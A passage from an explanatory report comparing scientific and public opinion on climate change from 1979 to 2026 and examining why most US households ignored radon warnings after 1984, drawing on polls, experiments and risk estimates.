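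The best estimate of climate sensitivity is therefore the same after more than 40 years, unlike the National Academy's shifting estimates of ozone loss. The main change is at the lower end of the range, where a sensitivity of 1.5°C was plausible in 1979 but is now very unlikely.

Scientists took longer to agree that the warming had begun and that people were causing it. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said the observed warming could still be natural. Its 1995 report found "a discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 the panel judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, meaning a chance of at least two in three. It raised that to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Scientists therefore agreed less in 1990 than they do today, which matters when comparing their opinions with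 the public's at that time.

### American opinion, 1981 to 2026

Most Americans had not heard of the problem when the Charney report appeared. In a 2007 review of two decades of US polls, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers found that 38 percent had heard or read about the greenhouse effect in 1981 and 39 percent in 1986. By 1990 the figure was 74 percent.

Part of that rise probably came from the testimony of James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. On 23 June 1988, a very hot day during a severe drought, he told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the recent warming was a real trend and not a natural fluctuation. He said, with a little less certainty, that the greenhouse effect was causing it. The story made front pages across the country. Many of Hansen's colleagues expected warming but thought it was too early to say it had started. Richard Kerr described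 their objections in *Science* in 1989 under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat".

Hansen's forecasts from that year have held up fairly well, though his middle scenario projected about 50% more warming than occurred over the next three decades. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found in 2019 that most of the excess came from overestimating future levels of methane and CFCs. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and the Montreal Protocol restricted them.

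Despite public awareness of climate change, concern rose and fell over the following decades. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* has the longest continuous record, from 1989 to March 2026. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" was 35 percent in 1989, 40 percent in 2000 and 26 percent in 2004. It rose to 41 percent in 2007, soon after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, then fell to 25 percent in 2011. Since 2017 it has stayed at 39 percent or more, reaching a high of 46 percent in 2020 and standing at 44 percent in 2026, nine points above its 1989 level.

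Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views on climate change at first. George H. W. Bush promised action on the greenhouse effect in his 1988 presidential campaign, and in the late 1990s about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of warming had begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said this, compared with about four in ten Republicans. They have become even more divided over the cause of warming. Gallup found in 2001 that 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans blamed human pollution. In 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62.

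In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming dropped from 77 percent in January 2007 to 57 percent in October 2009. Most of the fall came before "Climategate", which people often blame for it. In that episode, in November 2009, emails between climate scientists were leaked, and critics said they showed manipulation of data. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession was the main cause, since belief fell as unemployment rose, and concern fell in Europe as well. The recession doesn't explain why belief fell so much more among Republicans than among Democrats.

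Concern has since recovered only among Democrats and independents. In Gallup's polls, an average of 69 percent of Democrats have worried a great deal since 2017, up from 49 percent between 2009 and 2016. Among Republicans, the average fell from 15 to 11 percent over the same periods, and the 2026 figure of 6 percent is the lowest on record. The share of Americans who think news reports underestimate the seriousness of warming rose from 38 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026, while the share who expect a serious threat to their own way of life fell from 48 to 45 percent.

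In a Pew survey of 3,524 adults, 39 percent of Republicans under 30 thought human activity was the main cause of climate change, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 or over (Kennedy and Pula 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). Democrats' answers varied little by age.

### Opinion outside the United States

The American division is unusual. In a 2018 study of about two dozen countries, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that conservatives in the United States were much more sceptical of climate change than liberals, but that the link between ideology and scepticism was weak or absent in most other countries. The link tended to be stronger where emissions per person were high, which suggests that political identity matters more where people have more to lose from cutting fossil fuels.

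Americans have also worried less than people in many other countries. In a 15-country Pew poll in 2006, 66 percent of Japanese and 65 percent of Indians who had heard of global warming worried about it a great deal, compared with 19 percent of Americans and 20 percent of Chinese. Gallup polls in 127 countries in the late 2000s found that almost everyone in Japan and the United States had heard of climate change, but well under half of people in much of Africa had, so many people at that time had no opinion to compare with the scientists'.

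More recent surveys find broad concern. In the 2021 World Risk Poll of more than 125,000 people in 121 countries, 67 percent called climate change a threat to people in their country. In a 2024 study of 125 countries, Peter Andre and colleagues found that 89 percent wanted their government to do more and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to help. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 percent of people in their country would give. But respondents did not have to give any money, and in an Ipsos survey the same year, climate change ranked about tenth among the issues that would influence people's votes.

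In Britain, scientists and the public may rank the threat of climate change the same. Keating, in *Research*, describes a survey in which risk experts and the public both put climate change first among threats for the next five to ten years. The experts worked on risk in general, so the survey doesn't show how climate scientists would rank it.

### Four gaps that surveys often merge

Scientists and the public can disagree about whether the planet is warming, whether people are causing it, how serious it is, and how it ranks against other problems. A person can agree with scientists on the first two and still give the issue little thought. The table compares surveys of scientists with recent US polls on each question.

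| Question | Scientists | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Is it happening? | 96 percent of active climate researchers (2009) | 68 percent (2026) |
| Are people the main cause? | 99 percent of climate researchers (2021) | 48 to 64 percent, depending on wording (2026) |
| How serious is it? | 88 percent of IPCC authors who replied call it a crisis (2021) | 39 percent call it a "very big problem" (2026) |
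| How high a priority is it? | Surveys rarely ask | 17th of 21 national issues (2023) |

The 2009 figure comes from Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, who surveyed 3,146 earth scientists. Among the 79 who mostly published on climate, 76 said temperatures had risen. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities who study how people communicate about the climate, found in April that 68 percent of the public thought warming was happening, 16 percent thought it wasn't and the rest didn't know. When interviewers pressed the undecided for a guess, the share who thought it was happening rose to 78 percent. The disagreement on this question is now fairly small.

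Krista Myers and colleagues found in 2021 that 91 percent of earth scientists, and almost 99 percent of the climate researchers among them, thought the warming was mostly human-made. The figures for the public depend heavily on the wording. Gallup asks people to choose between human pollution and natural changes, and 64 percent choose pollution. Kennedy and Pula's survey for Pew also offered "no solid evidence" and "not sure", and only 48 percent picked human activity. Pew's figure has stayed between 45 and 53 percent since 2016. YouGov (2026) fell between Gallup and Pew at 59 percent, the same as the Yale and George Mason figure. Many Americans seem to accept the human cause if pressed but don't hold the view firmly.

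Scientists agree less about the severity of climate change than about its cause. The 88 percent comes from a *Nature* survey of scientists who wrote the IPCC's 2021 report, and only 92 of the 233 contacted replied, so those who felt strongly may be overrepresented. In 2007, Stephen Farnsworth and Robert Lichter surveyed 489 American earth and atmospheric scientists, of whom 41 percent expected very great danger in the next 50 to 100 years, 44 percent moderate danger and 13 percent little danger. Someone who accepts the human cause but expects moderate harm therefore holds a view that many scientists share, though many others expect worse.

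A 2009 Pew comparison is better evidence that scientists were more alarmed than the public, because Pew asked the same questions of the public and of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who work in every field of science. Seventy percent of the scientists and 47 percent of the public called global warming a very serious problem, while 84 percent of the scientists and 49 percent of the public said people were causing it. The gap was wider on the cause, a question of fact, than on seriousness. This is some evidence that people can worry about the weather or the future without accepting the scientists' explanation, though it may also reflect the scientists' own disagreement about severity.

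The public's priorities have changed least. In Pew's January 2009 poll, global warming ranked last of 20 issues, with 30 percent calling it a top priority for the president and Congress. In 2023 it ranked 17th of 21, with 37 percent. Even among environmental problems, it ranks in the middle. UPI (2026) reported that in the March Gallup survey, 50 percent of Americans worried a great deal about polluted rivers and lakes and 46 percent about the environmental impact of AI data centres, while fewer worried that much about climate change. EPA staff noticed a similar ordering in 1987.

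Climate change also gets little attention in daily life. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 66 percent were at least somewhat worried, but 69 percent rarely or never discussed the subject with family or friends. Thirty-nine percent heard about it in the media at least once a month, down from a high of 57 percent a few years earlier. A survey of climate scientists cannot settle how high a country should rank the problem, because the ranking also depends on the value of schools, hospitals and lower taxes, and climate scientists have no special authority on those.

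Within these national averages, opinion differs widely by party and ideology. In the Pew survey, 87 percent of liberal Democrats and 14 percent of conservative Republicans thought people were the main cause. Liberal Democrats' views are close to the scientists', so most of the gap between scientists and the public comes from Republicans and, to a lesser extent, independents.

### Organised doubt and balanced news

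One explanation for the public's division is that companies with an interest in fossil fuels paid to create doubt. The best-known case for this is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a few prominent physicists, some of whom had worked with the tobacco industry, used conservative research institutes to question the science of acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. In 1998 a team that included oil industry representatives drafted a plan with the stated aim of making ordinary citizens recognise uncertainties in climate science. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had, from the late 1970s, forecast warming of about 0.2°C per decade, close to what followed, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain such forecasts were.

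These documents prove that the campaign existed and that some of its sponsors knew its message was wrong. Its effect on opinion is harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same country without the campaign. Experiments do show that such messages can change people's views. The studies in *The gateway (mis)belief model* exposed people to misinformation about scientific agreement. In the second study, according to PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, the misinformation reduced participants' belief that humans cause climate change, their concern about it and their willingness to support measures against it, even though they were mostly liberal and well educated.

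The main problem with this account is that Democrats and Republicans heard much of the same material but reacted differently. The public as a whole also became more concerned between 2004 and 2007, after more than a decade of the campaign. Defenders of this account can answer that the campaign was aimed mainly at conservatives, through institutes and broadcasters they trusted. That seems right, but it makes the effect of industry money hard to separate from that of party loyalty.

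Journalists may have amplified the doubt by trying to be fair. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were causing the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. A reader would have concluded that scientists were evenly split. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the analysis for later years and found that such newspapers had almost stopped balancing the two views this way by 2006.

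Belief in warming then fell sharply between 2007 and 2009, so newspaper balance cannot explain the drop. Cable television could have played a part, because Fox News continued to give sceptics much more time than its rivals. Its viewers were less likely to accept the science, but many chose the channel because they already agreed with it. Balanced coverage probably explains more about the 1990s, when it helped to hide the growing agreement among scientists.

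### Party leaders and cultural cognition

Most people can't check climate models, so they may take their view from politicians they trust. Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this in 1997 by surveying Americans before and after President Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Average opinion nationally barely changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved further apart. Robert Brulle and colleagues later combined 74 polls from 2002 to 2010 and found that statements and votes by party leaders, along with the state of the economy, predicted changes in public concern much better than the publication of scientific findings did.

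Polls of this kind can't fully separate politicians' influence on voters from voters' influence on politicians. It is also unclear which leaders mattered. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of American news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories far more often than Republican sceptics or industry groups did. They suggest that many Republicans were reacting against Democrats such as Al Gore more than following their own leaders. If so, the people who did most to raise the alarm about climate change may also have helped to divide the public.

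Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues asked in 2012 whether people underrated the risk of climate change because they didn't understand the science. They tested the scientific knowledge and numerical skill of 1,540 American adults and asked them to rate the risk from 0 to 10. If lack of understanding were the cause, people with higher scores should have been more concerned. Overall, they were very slightly less concerned, with a correlation of −0.05 for scientific knowledge. This was because higher scores went with more concern among people with egalitarian and communal values, but with less concern among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom. The gap between the two groups was widest among the highest scorers.

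Kahan calls his explanation cultural cognition. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but a person who disagrees with their group can lose the respect of friends and colleagues. It is therefore in people's interest to share their group's view, and those who are best at reasoning are also best at defending it. The theory does not require anyone to be stupid or dishonest, and it predicts that teaching more science will not bring the groups together.

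The 2026 Pew survey supports part of this. Kennedy and Pula found that 63 percent of Democrats with a high school education or less blamed human activity, compared with 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans the figure was 20 percent at both levels, so the gap between the parties grew from 43 to 70 points. But Republicans with a postgraduate degree were no less likely to accept the human cause than those with the least education. They were less likely to answer "not sure" (10 percent, compared with 26 percent) and more likely to believe in natural causes (48 percent, compared with 29 percent).

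Both studies only compare people who already differ in knowledge or education, so they can't show that reasoning itself drives people apart. Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested that directly in 2023 by asking people to judge arguments about climate change, some of them under time pressure or while remembering something else. People who could think for longer gave answers more consistent with what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers allowed for those earlier beliefs, more thinking did not increase the influence of party. An honest person who has heard mostly sceptical sources for years would also judge new arguments by their existing beliefs. The wider gap among the well informed is well supported, but Kahan's explanation for it is still in dispute.

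### Telling people how far scientists agree

Many Americans don't know that climate scientists agree that global warming is happening. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 54 percent said most scientists think it is happening, while 25 percent thought there was a lot of disagreement. Some researchers therefore propose telling the public that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The figure usually comes from a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues of nearly 12,000 abstracts of scientific papers. About two thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause, and 97 percent of the rest supported a human cause. Critics have objected to leaving out the papers that took no position, but surveys of scientists give similar results.

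The largest international experiment devoted to this message is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). It randomly assigned 10,527 people to read a control text, the 97 percent message, or a longer version adding that 88 percent of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. The table gives the effect of the 97 percent message alone compared with the control text, measured in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers.

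| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of the control group. The average reader was more worried than only 52 percent of that group. The message corrected people's beliefs about scientists but hardly changed their beliefs about the climate, and the data slightly favoured no effect on support for action. Adding the 88 percent figure made no difference to worry or support.

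Before reading anything, the participants, two thirds of whom had a university degree, guessed on average that 85 percent of scientists agreed. Representative surveys in six European countries have found average guesses of 65 to 71 percent. The effects might therefore be larger in the general population, which has more to learn.

An earlier paper, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, supports the same conclusion. It combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 on a similar scale and their own belief in the facts by 0.12.

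*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) gives more hopeful results for policy. It pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants to test whether learning about the agreement changes people's beliefs and worry, and whether these in turn raise support for action. It found statistically significant increases at every step, including support. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 27-country result, which compared support in the two groups directly and could easily have missed a very small effect. But the analysis also assumes that worry raises support. The experiments randomly assigned only the message, so people who worry more may support action for other reasons.

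Some critics fear that the message provokes resistance among people who feel pushed. Rode (2022) notes that a 2019 study by Yanni Ma and colleagues found that the message indirectly reduced policy support by provoking such resistance, but did not establish the total effect. The 27-country experiment found no sign of a backlash among right-leaning participants, who changed their estimates of scientific agreement slightly more than others, probably because they had started further from the true figure. This is evidence against the strongest versions of cultural cognition, which predict that people will reject evidence their group dislikes.

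Effects in single countries can look larger. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that the message raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. When researchers test many messages in dozens of countries, some large differences will appear by chance. The 27-country study found evidence that the effect on support did not vary between countries.

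*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes the most recent large American test of the ten most-cited strategies for persuading people about climate change, which had more than 13,000 participants. Messages about scientific agreement were the most effective at convincing people that temperatures had risen, but they raised belief by only a few percentage points. Several messages shifted attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans, but none increased donations to environmental groups.

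## Radon in homes since 1984: a warning that most households did not act on

Late in 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at the Limerick nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, kept setting off its radiation alarms as he arrived for work. The source was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. It had built up in his house in Boyertown to about 2,700 picocuries per litre (pCi/L), according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear-plant alarms started concern*. The EPA now advises owners to fix a house if the level reaches 4 pCi/L.

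Scientists already knew that radon caused lung cancer in miners, but they had not expected such levels in a home. Chern, a former EPA press officer, wrote in EPA Journal in August 1986 that when Bill Belanger, the EPA's regional radiation expert, heard the reading, he asked whether his colleague had misplaced the decimal point by a couple of places. Belanger doubted that the only affected homeowner would happen to work at a nuclear plant, and officials soon found other houses with high levels along the Reading Prong, a uranium-bearing rock formation that runs through Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York.

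In September 1988 the EPA and the US Public Health Service advised Americans to test every home below the third floor. Two years later, most people had heard of radon, but fewer than 5 percent of homes had been tested. The radon warning concerned people's own lungs, yet it had much less effect than the 1974 ozone warning, which within two or three years had changed what many Americans bought.

### From the soil to the lung

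Uranium in rock and soil decays in steps into radium and then radon. The main form of radon has a half-life of 3.8 days, which gives it time to move through the soil and enter a building through cracks, joints and gaps around pipes. It disperses outdoors but collects indoors, especially in the lowest rooms.

A house can also draw in radon when air escapes through an open window. In October 1985 Belanger took a US senator to a Boyertown house where repairs had brought the radon down almost to the recommended level. That day he measured more than 100 times as much. He found one bedroom window open on the downwind side. Air was rushing out of it, and the house was drawing in replacement air through its foundation. He closed the window and opened one in the basement on the upwind side, and the level halved within an hour.

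Radon is chemically inert, so people breathe most of it back out. The danger comes from the solid elements it decays into, including two forms of polonium, which cling to dust and lodge in the airways. They emit alpha particles, which travel too short a distance to reach other organs but can damage DNA in the cells lining the lung.

The National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Radon* (1999) explains why even low levels of radon might be harmful. One alpha particle can cause major genetic changes in a cell, and most cancers start from a single damaged cell. At household levels, alpha particles rarely hit the same lung cell twice in a lifetime, so halving the radon should halve the number of damaged cells but not reduce the damage to each one. This is the main biological argument for assuming that risk is proportional to exposure, though the council's committee could not rule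 out a threshold below which radon is harmless.

### From miners' exposures to household risk

The risk estimates that the EPA still uses come from 11 studies of about 68,000 male underground miners, some 2,700 of whom had died of lung cancer. Researchers measure miners' exposure in working level months. One working level month is 170 hours, or roughly a month of shifts, at one working level, which is a set concentration of radon's decay products in the air. The exposed miners accumulated an average of 164 working level months in under six years.

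To apply this to homes, the EPA (2003) assumed that people spend 70 percent of their time indoors. On that basis, 1 pCi/L in a home gives 0.144 working level months a year. Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, each working level month carries a 0.0538 percent chance of a fatal lung cancer. For someone who lives for 75 years at the action level of 4 pCi/L, the sum is:

4 × 0.144 × 75 ≈ 43 working level months

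43 × 0.0538 percent ≈ 2.3 percent

That person receives about a quarter of the average miner's exposure, spread over a lifetime. The Watras house would have exposed an occupant to nearly 400 working level months a year, more than twice the average miner's total.

The 2.3 percent figure is an average of very different risks for smokers and nonsmokers. Radon multiplies a person's existing risk of lung cancer, which is far higher for smokers. The table shows the lifetime risks in the EPA's *Health Risk of Radon*.

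| Radon level (pCi/L) | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 smokers | Deaths per 1,000 people who never smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 260 | 36 |
| 10 | 150 | 18 |
| 4 | 62 | 7 |
| 2 | 32 | 4 |
| 1.3 (average home) | 20 | 2 |

Cutting the radon level in a home from 4 to 2 picocuries per liter would prevent about 30 deaths per 1,000 smokers but only 3 or 4 per 1,000 people who never smoked. Smokers would benefit much more from quitting than from reducing radon.

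The EPA attributed 21,100 of the 157,400 US lung cancer deaths in 1995 to radon, with a range of 8,000 to 45,000. About 2,900 of the radon deaths were among people who had never smoked. Fixing every house above the action level would prevent only about a quarter of the radon deaths, because most of the population's exposure comes from the far more numerous houses below that level.

### The critics and the household studies

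In *Radon Today* (1991), Philip Abelson, a physicist and science adviser to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, disputed these estimates. He argued that the early uranium mines were very different from homes. They were dusty and unventilated, and most of the miners smoked. In 1955 inspectors measured radon in only four of more than 2,000 mines. Many readings came from the miners themselves and tended to be too low, which would make each unit of radon look more dangerous than it was. Nobody had proved that risk falls linearly with exposure down to household levels.

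Abelson also pointed out that in the three states with the most radon in living areas, lung cancer killed 41 people per 100,000 a year, compared with 66 in the three states with the least. The physicist Bernard Cohen later found a similar pattern across US counties.

The geographical argument turned out to be the weakest, because smoking habits vary along with radon. *Radon in homes and risk of lung cancer* (Darby, Hill and colleagues, 2005) combined 13 studies from nine European countries, comparing 7,148 people who had lung cancer with 14,208 who did not. Among people without lung cancer, 39 percent of those in the homes with the least radon had never smoked, compared with 48 percent in the homes with the most. When the researchers ignored smoking, the risk of lung cancer seemed to rise by only 2.3 percent for each additional 100 becquerels per cubic metre (2.7 pCi/L), but it rose by 8.4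 percent when they compared people with similar smoking histories.

Even that figure was probably too low. Radon in the same house varies randomly from year to year, which makes a real effect look weaker. Correcting for this variation raised the estimated increase to 16 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 31. The link held among homes below 200 becquerels, though the data could not exclude a threshold as high as 150, almost exactly the EPA's action level.

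Seven North American studies had similar results. *Residential radon and risk of lung cancer* (2005) found that the odds of lung cancer were 11 percent higher at 100 becquerels, close to the 12 percent predicted from the miners' data. *A combined analysis of North American case-control studies of residential radon* (2006), by Krewski, Lubin and colleagues, found an increase of 18 percent where the measurements were most complete. If poor measurement had created the effect, one would expect a smaller increase there.

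These studies provide stronger evidence that household radon causes lung cancer than they do about how many people it kills. If the corrected European figure applied to the average American home, radon would have caused about 7 percent of lung cancer deaths in 1995, or roughly 11,000. That is within the EPA's range but about half its central estimate. The difference is larger for people who never smoked. At the action level, the European figures imply about 1 extra lung cancer per 1,000 never-smokers by age 75, while the EPA expects 7 deaths per 1,000 over a lifetime. The age limit explains part of this difference. The EPA also assumed that radon raises the risk proportionately more in people who never smoked, but Darby and colleagues found no sign of that.

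Newer evidence has not changed the risk estimates much. *Human Health Impacts of Residential Radon Exposure*, a 2022 review of 55 studies, found lung cancer more common among exposed people but no significant increase per 100 becquerels. However, the review combined published results from very different studies, and Darby and colleagues had found that such disagreements between studies disappeared when they analysed each participant's data in the same way. *Updated risk models for lung cancer due to radon exposure* reports risks close to the older estimate for uranium miners hired from 1960 onwards, and a risk about two fifths lower for miners of all periods.

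Abelson was right about some of the EPA's publicity. In autumn 1988 the agency's head, Lee Thomas, said on television that up to a third of American homes exceeded the action level. Some of the agency's estimates came from state surveys that oversampled high-radon areas. The EPA's *A Citizen's Guide to Radon* (2025) puts the share at nearly 1 in 15, the figure Abelson defended.

### Studies of testing and repair

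Neil Weinstein and Peter Sandman, then at Rutgers University, began surveying New Jersey homeowners in 1986. Most knew about radon and accepted that it was dangerous, but they tended to think their own house was less likely to have a problem than their neighbours' houses. This belief gave them a reason not to test, although only a test could show whether they were right.

In New York, the economist V. Kerry Smith and his colleagues studied about 2,300 homeowners who had agreed to have radon monitors in their homes. They sent the homeowners different explanations of their readings, including a one-page fact sheet and longer booklets that varied in tone and in how many numbers they used. The fact sheet did worst and tended to leave people with low readings more worried than necessary. The wording affected what people believed, but these households had volunteered for a test, so the study provided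 little evidence about people who would never test.

Weinstein, Sandman and their colleagues later ran an experiment with about 1,900 homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, to compare the effects of warning people about radon and making testing easier. Some homeowners watched a video about the likelihood of high radon in local homes. Others watched a video about how easy testing was and received an order form for a kit. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. Among people who hadn't decided whether to test, 42 percent of those who saw the risk video moved at least a step closer to testing, compared with 19 percent of the control group. The risk video made almost no difference among people who already planned to test. Ten percent of them ordered a kit after watching it, compared with 8 percent of the control group. About a third of those who got the practical video and order form ordered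 one.

In 1988, a television station and a supermarket chain in Washington, DC, promoted cheap radon test kits, and shoppers bought roughly 100,000. But James Doyle and colleagues later found that very few buyers had reduced the radon in their homes. Many never sent the kit to a laboratory, and some who got high readings did nothing more.

Owners who know they have a serious radon problem are more likely to act. In a survey of about 1,100 New York households with radon above the action level, published in 1999, around 60 percent said they had tried to lower it, though some did so by opening windows. Federal health officials estimated that in 2007 only about one in ten homes with high radon nationwide had a working system to remove it. Most of the others had probably never been tested.

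### Hazard and outrage

Sandman used radon to explain why the size of a danger predicts public alarm so poorly. He called the expected harm "hazard", a narrower use of the word than usual, and everything else that makes people angry or afraid "outrage". People feel more outrage when a danger is imposed by someone else, is industrial, or seems unfair, or when they distrust whoever is in charge. Radon scores low on almost all of these. It comes from the soil, not from a company, and collects in homes, where people feel safe and in control.

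Radon from industrial waste has caused much more alarm than natural radon. In 1986 New Jersey planned to move soil contaminated with radium waste from an old factory out of three suburbs and into a disused quarry in rural Vernon Township. Officials considered the risk very small, but thousands of people protested, some threatened to block the trucks, and the state dropped the plan. Sandman pointed out that many houses in the area had natural radon, which was probably a greater danger to the protesters, and that few owners had tested for it.

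Government treated the two sources differently as well. Before the Watras case, Belanger had encountered radiation in a house only in Lansdowne, Pennsylvania, where a professor had refined radium at home in the 1940s. Belanger measured 0.3 working levels there and thought it extraordinarily high. The EPA evacuated the house and listed it for cleanup under Superfund, the federal programme for toxic waste sites. The Watras house measured 13 working levels, more than 40 times as much. The state advised the family to leave, and the local electricity company helped to fix the house. For other homes on the Reading Prong, the EPA's policy was to give advice and let owners decide what to do, usually at their own expense. In 1986 Congress generally barred Superfund from dealing with natural radon. The law explains why officials acted differently, but lawmakers may have been responding to the same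 sense that contamination counts as pollution only when someone caused it.

Abelson thought the public was right not to worry, and he explained its calm in much the same way. He wrote that smokers react strongly to tiny amounts of industrial chemicals because others have imposed the risk, but that people assume a natural product can't be very bad.

In 1990, JoAnne Martin, who worked for a radon company, tried to show in *Startling Radon Risk Comparisons* that radon's name was part of the reason people worried so little about it. She asked people to rank causes of death, then to rank them again with a new threat called "Toxica", which was radon under another name. Nobody ranked radon first, but 17 percent ranked Toxica first. The survey is weak evidence, since fewer than 8 percent of the 500 people contacted replied, and Martin told them how many people Toxica killed but not how many radon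 killed. She also described Toxica as naturally occurring, so the result suggests, if anything, that people can be alarmed by a hazard even when they know it is natural.

Outrage is also hard to separate from cost. In 1986, a Pennsylvania owner could often fix a house for $1,000 or less if the radon's entry points were easy to find, but a finished basement could raise the cost to many thousands. A high test result could also lower the price of the house. People who got high readings were not always calm, and Belanger described callers who broke down crying because they feared their families would die of lung cancer.

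The EPA tried to make other people feel some of that fear. In 1989 it worked with the Advertising Council, which produces public service campaigns, on a television spot that compared high radon exposure to hundreds of chest X-rays a year and flashed an image of a child's skeleton on its mother's lap. Abelson reports that the response was modest. If Sandman is right, the spot could frighten viewers but gave them nobody to be angry with. In 1990 the EPA circulated a draft of a new guide for householders in the same alarming style. Many reviewers objected, some warning that it would damage the agency's credibility, and the EPA did not issue it.

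### House sales, rules and budgets

The sale of a house removes several of these obstacles. Buyers are already paying for inspections, want to find faults before they commit, and can ask the seller to pay for repairs. Doyle and colleagues thought that reaching people during a sale was more promising than running a general campaign. Since 2008, Illinois has required sellers to give buyers information about radon and any earlier test results. Montgomery County, Maryland, went further in 2016 and required a test before the sale of most single-family houses. The share of tests that come from sales varies by place. In Delaware, sales accounted for just over 200 of about 1,300 homes tested in the latest reporting year, according to the EPA (2026).

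Rules can also reach people who would never order a test kit. Wisconsin has required licensed childcare providers to test since 2023, and more than 40 centres fixed high radon levels in the year to September 2025. Several Maryland counties have adopted a building code for radon-resistant new houses. Martin reported that after Sweden set national limits, owners repaired 53 percent of existing houses with high levels, and 95 percent of new houses met the standard. That is far better than the American record, though Sweden started earlier.

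Local news can still prompt people to test. When the public library in Rye, New Hampshire, found high radon and closed for about a month of repairs, requests for test kits rose. But neighbours can prevent people from reducing radon in their homes. In Delaware, a homeowners' association blocked residents from installing radon systems because of how they looked, until the state programme helped residents persuade the association to allow them.

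It is unclear how many American homes have been tested. The EPA's guide says only that millions of people have tested, and its 2026 report lists tests and repairs by state without giving a national share. The EPA's radon programme also has an uncertain future. President Trump's budget for 2026 proposed ending both the grants that support state radon work and the EPA's own programme, which had cost about $3.1 million the year before, according to *The Radon Reporter* (2025), the magazine of the trade association AARST. Congress did not accept the cuts. AARST reported that the administration proposed them again in April 2026, arguing that states should pay for local work and that many of the programmes it wanted to end "are mature or have accomplished their purpose".

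## Why slow and scattered harms cause little alarm

When the EPA found in 1987 that Americans ranked global warming last of 15 environmental problems, Frederick Allen offered three reasons in EPA Journal. Its consequences were far in the future and outside ordinary experience, it had so many causes that there was no obvious "scapegoat", and most people knew little about it. He expected people to rank it much higher once they knew more.

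Psychologists have since proposed more specific causes, some of which have held up much better in tests than others. Any explanation has to account for nuclear waste, which is among the hazards that alarm the public most, even though it could harm unidentifiable people thousands of years from now. Delay and unknown victims therefore can't be enough by themselves to keep people calm.

### Familiarity and blame

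Allen's prediction could soon be tested, because by 1990 most Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect. But in Gallup's polls, the share who worried a great deal was only nine points higher in 2026 than in 1989, despite 37 years of news coverage. Ignorance probably explains much of the low ranking in 1987 but much less of the public's limited alarm since then.

Unfamiliarity can also make people worry more, as the psychometric studies found. In *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks*, Timmons, Papadopoulos and Lunn (2024) asked 800 adults in Ireland to rate several hazards. Participants whose instructions mentioned the electromagnetic fields from phones and masts, which have no known effect on health at ordinary levels, rated them as riskier than other participants did. Mentioning carbon monoxide, which the Irish public knows better, did not raise its rating.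 People seldom bring up electromagnetic fields when asked about the risks in their lives, although a third of Europeans have told pollsters they are highly concerned about them. An unfamiliar hazard can therefore score high in a survey but rarely come to mind otherwise.

The evidence on blame is more favourable to Allen. Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin found in 2014 that people judged the same harm more severely if humans had caused it than if nature had, which fits Sandman's account of outrage and radon. The effect of blame on concern about climate change is harder to judge. Campaigners have since blamed the problem chiefly on oil companies, but concern has grown mostly among Democrats, who had other reasons to worry more.

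### One victim or millions

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people would send money to save one sick girl but would hardly notice if worse hospitals led to a few more deaths. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more to a particular victim even when they know nothing about that victim. The researchers asked for donations to build a house for a poor family. People gave more when the letter said the family "has been selected" than when it said the family "will be selected", though neither letter described the family.

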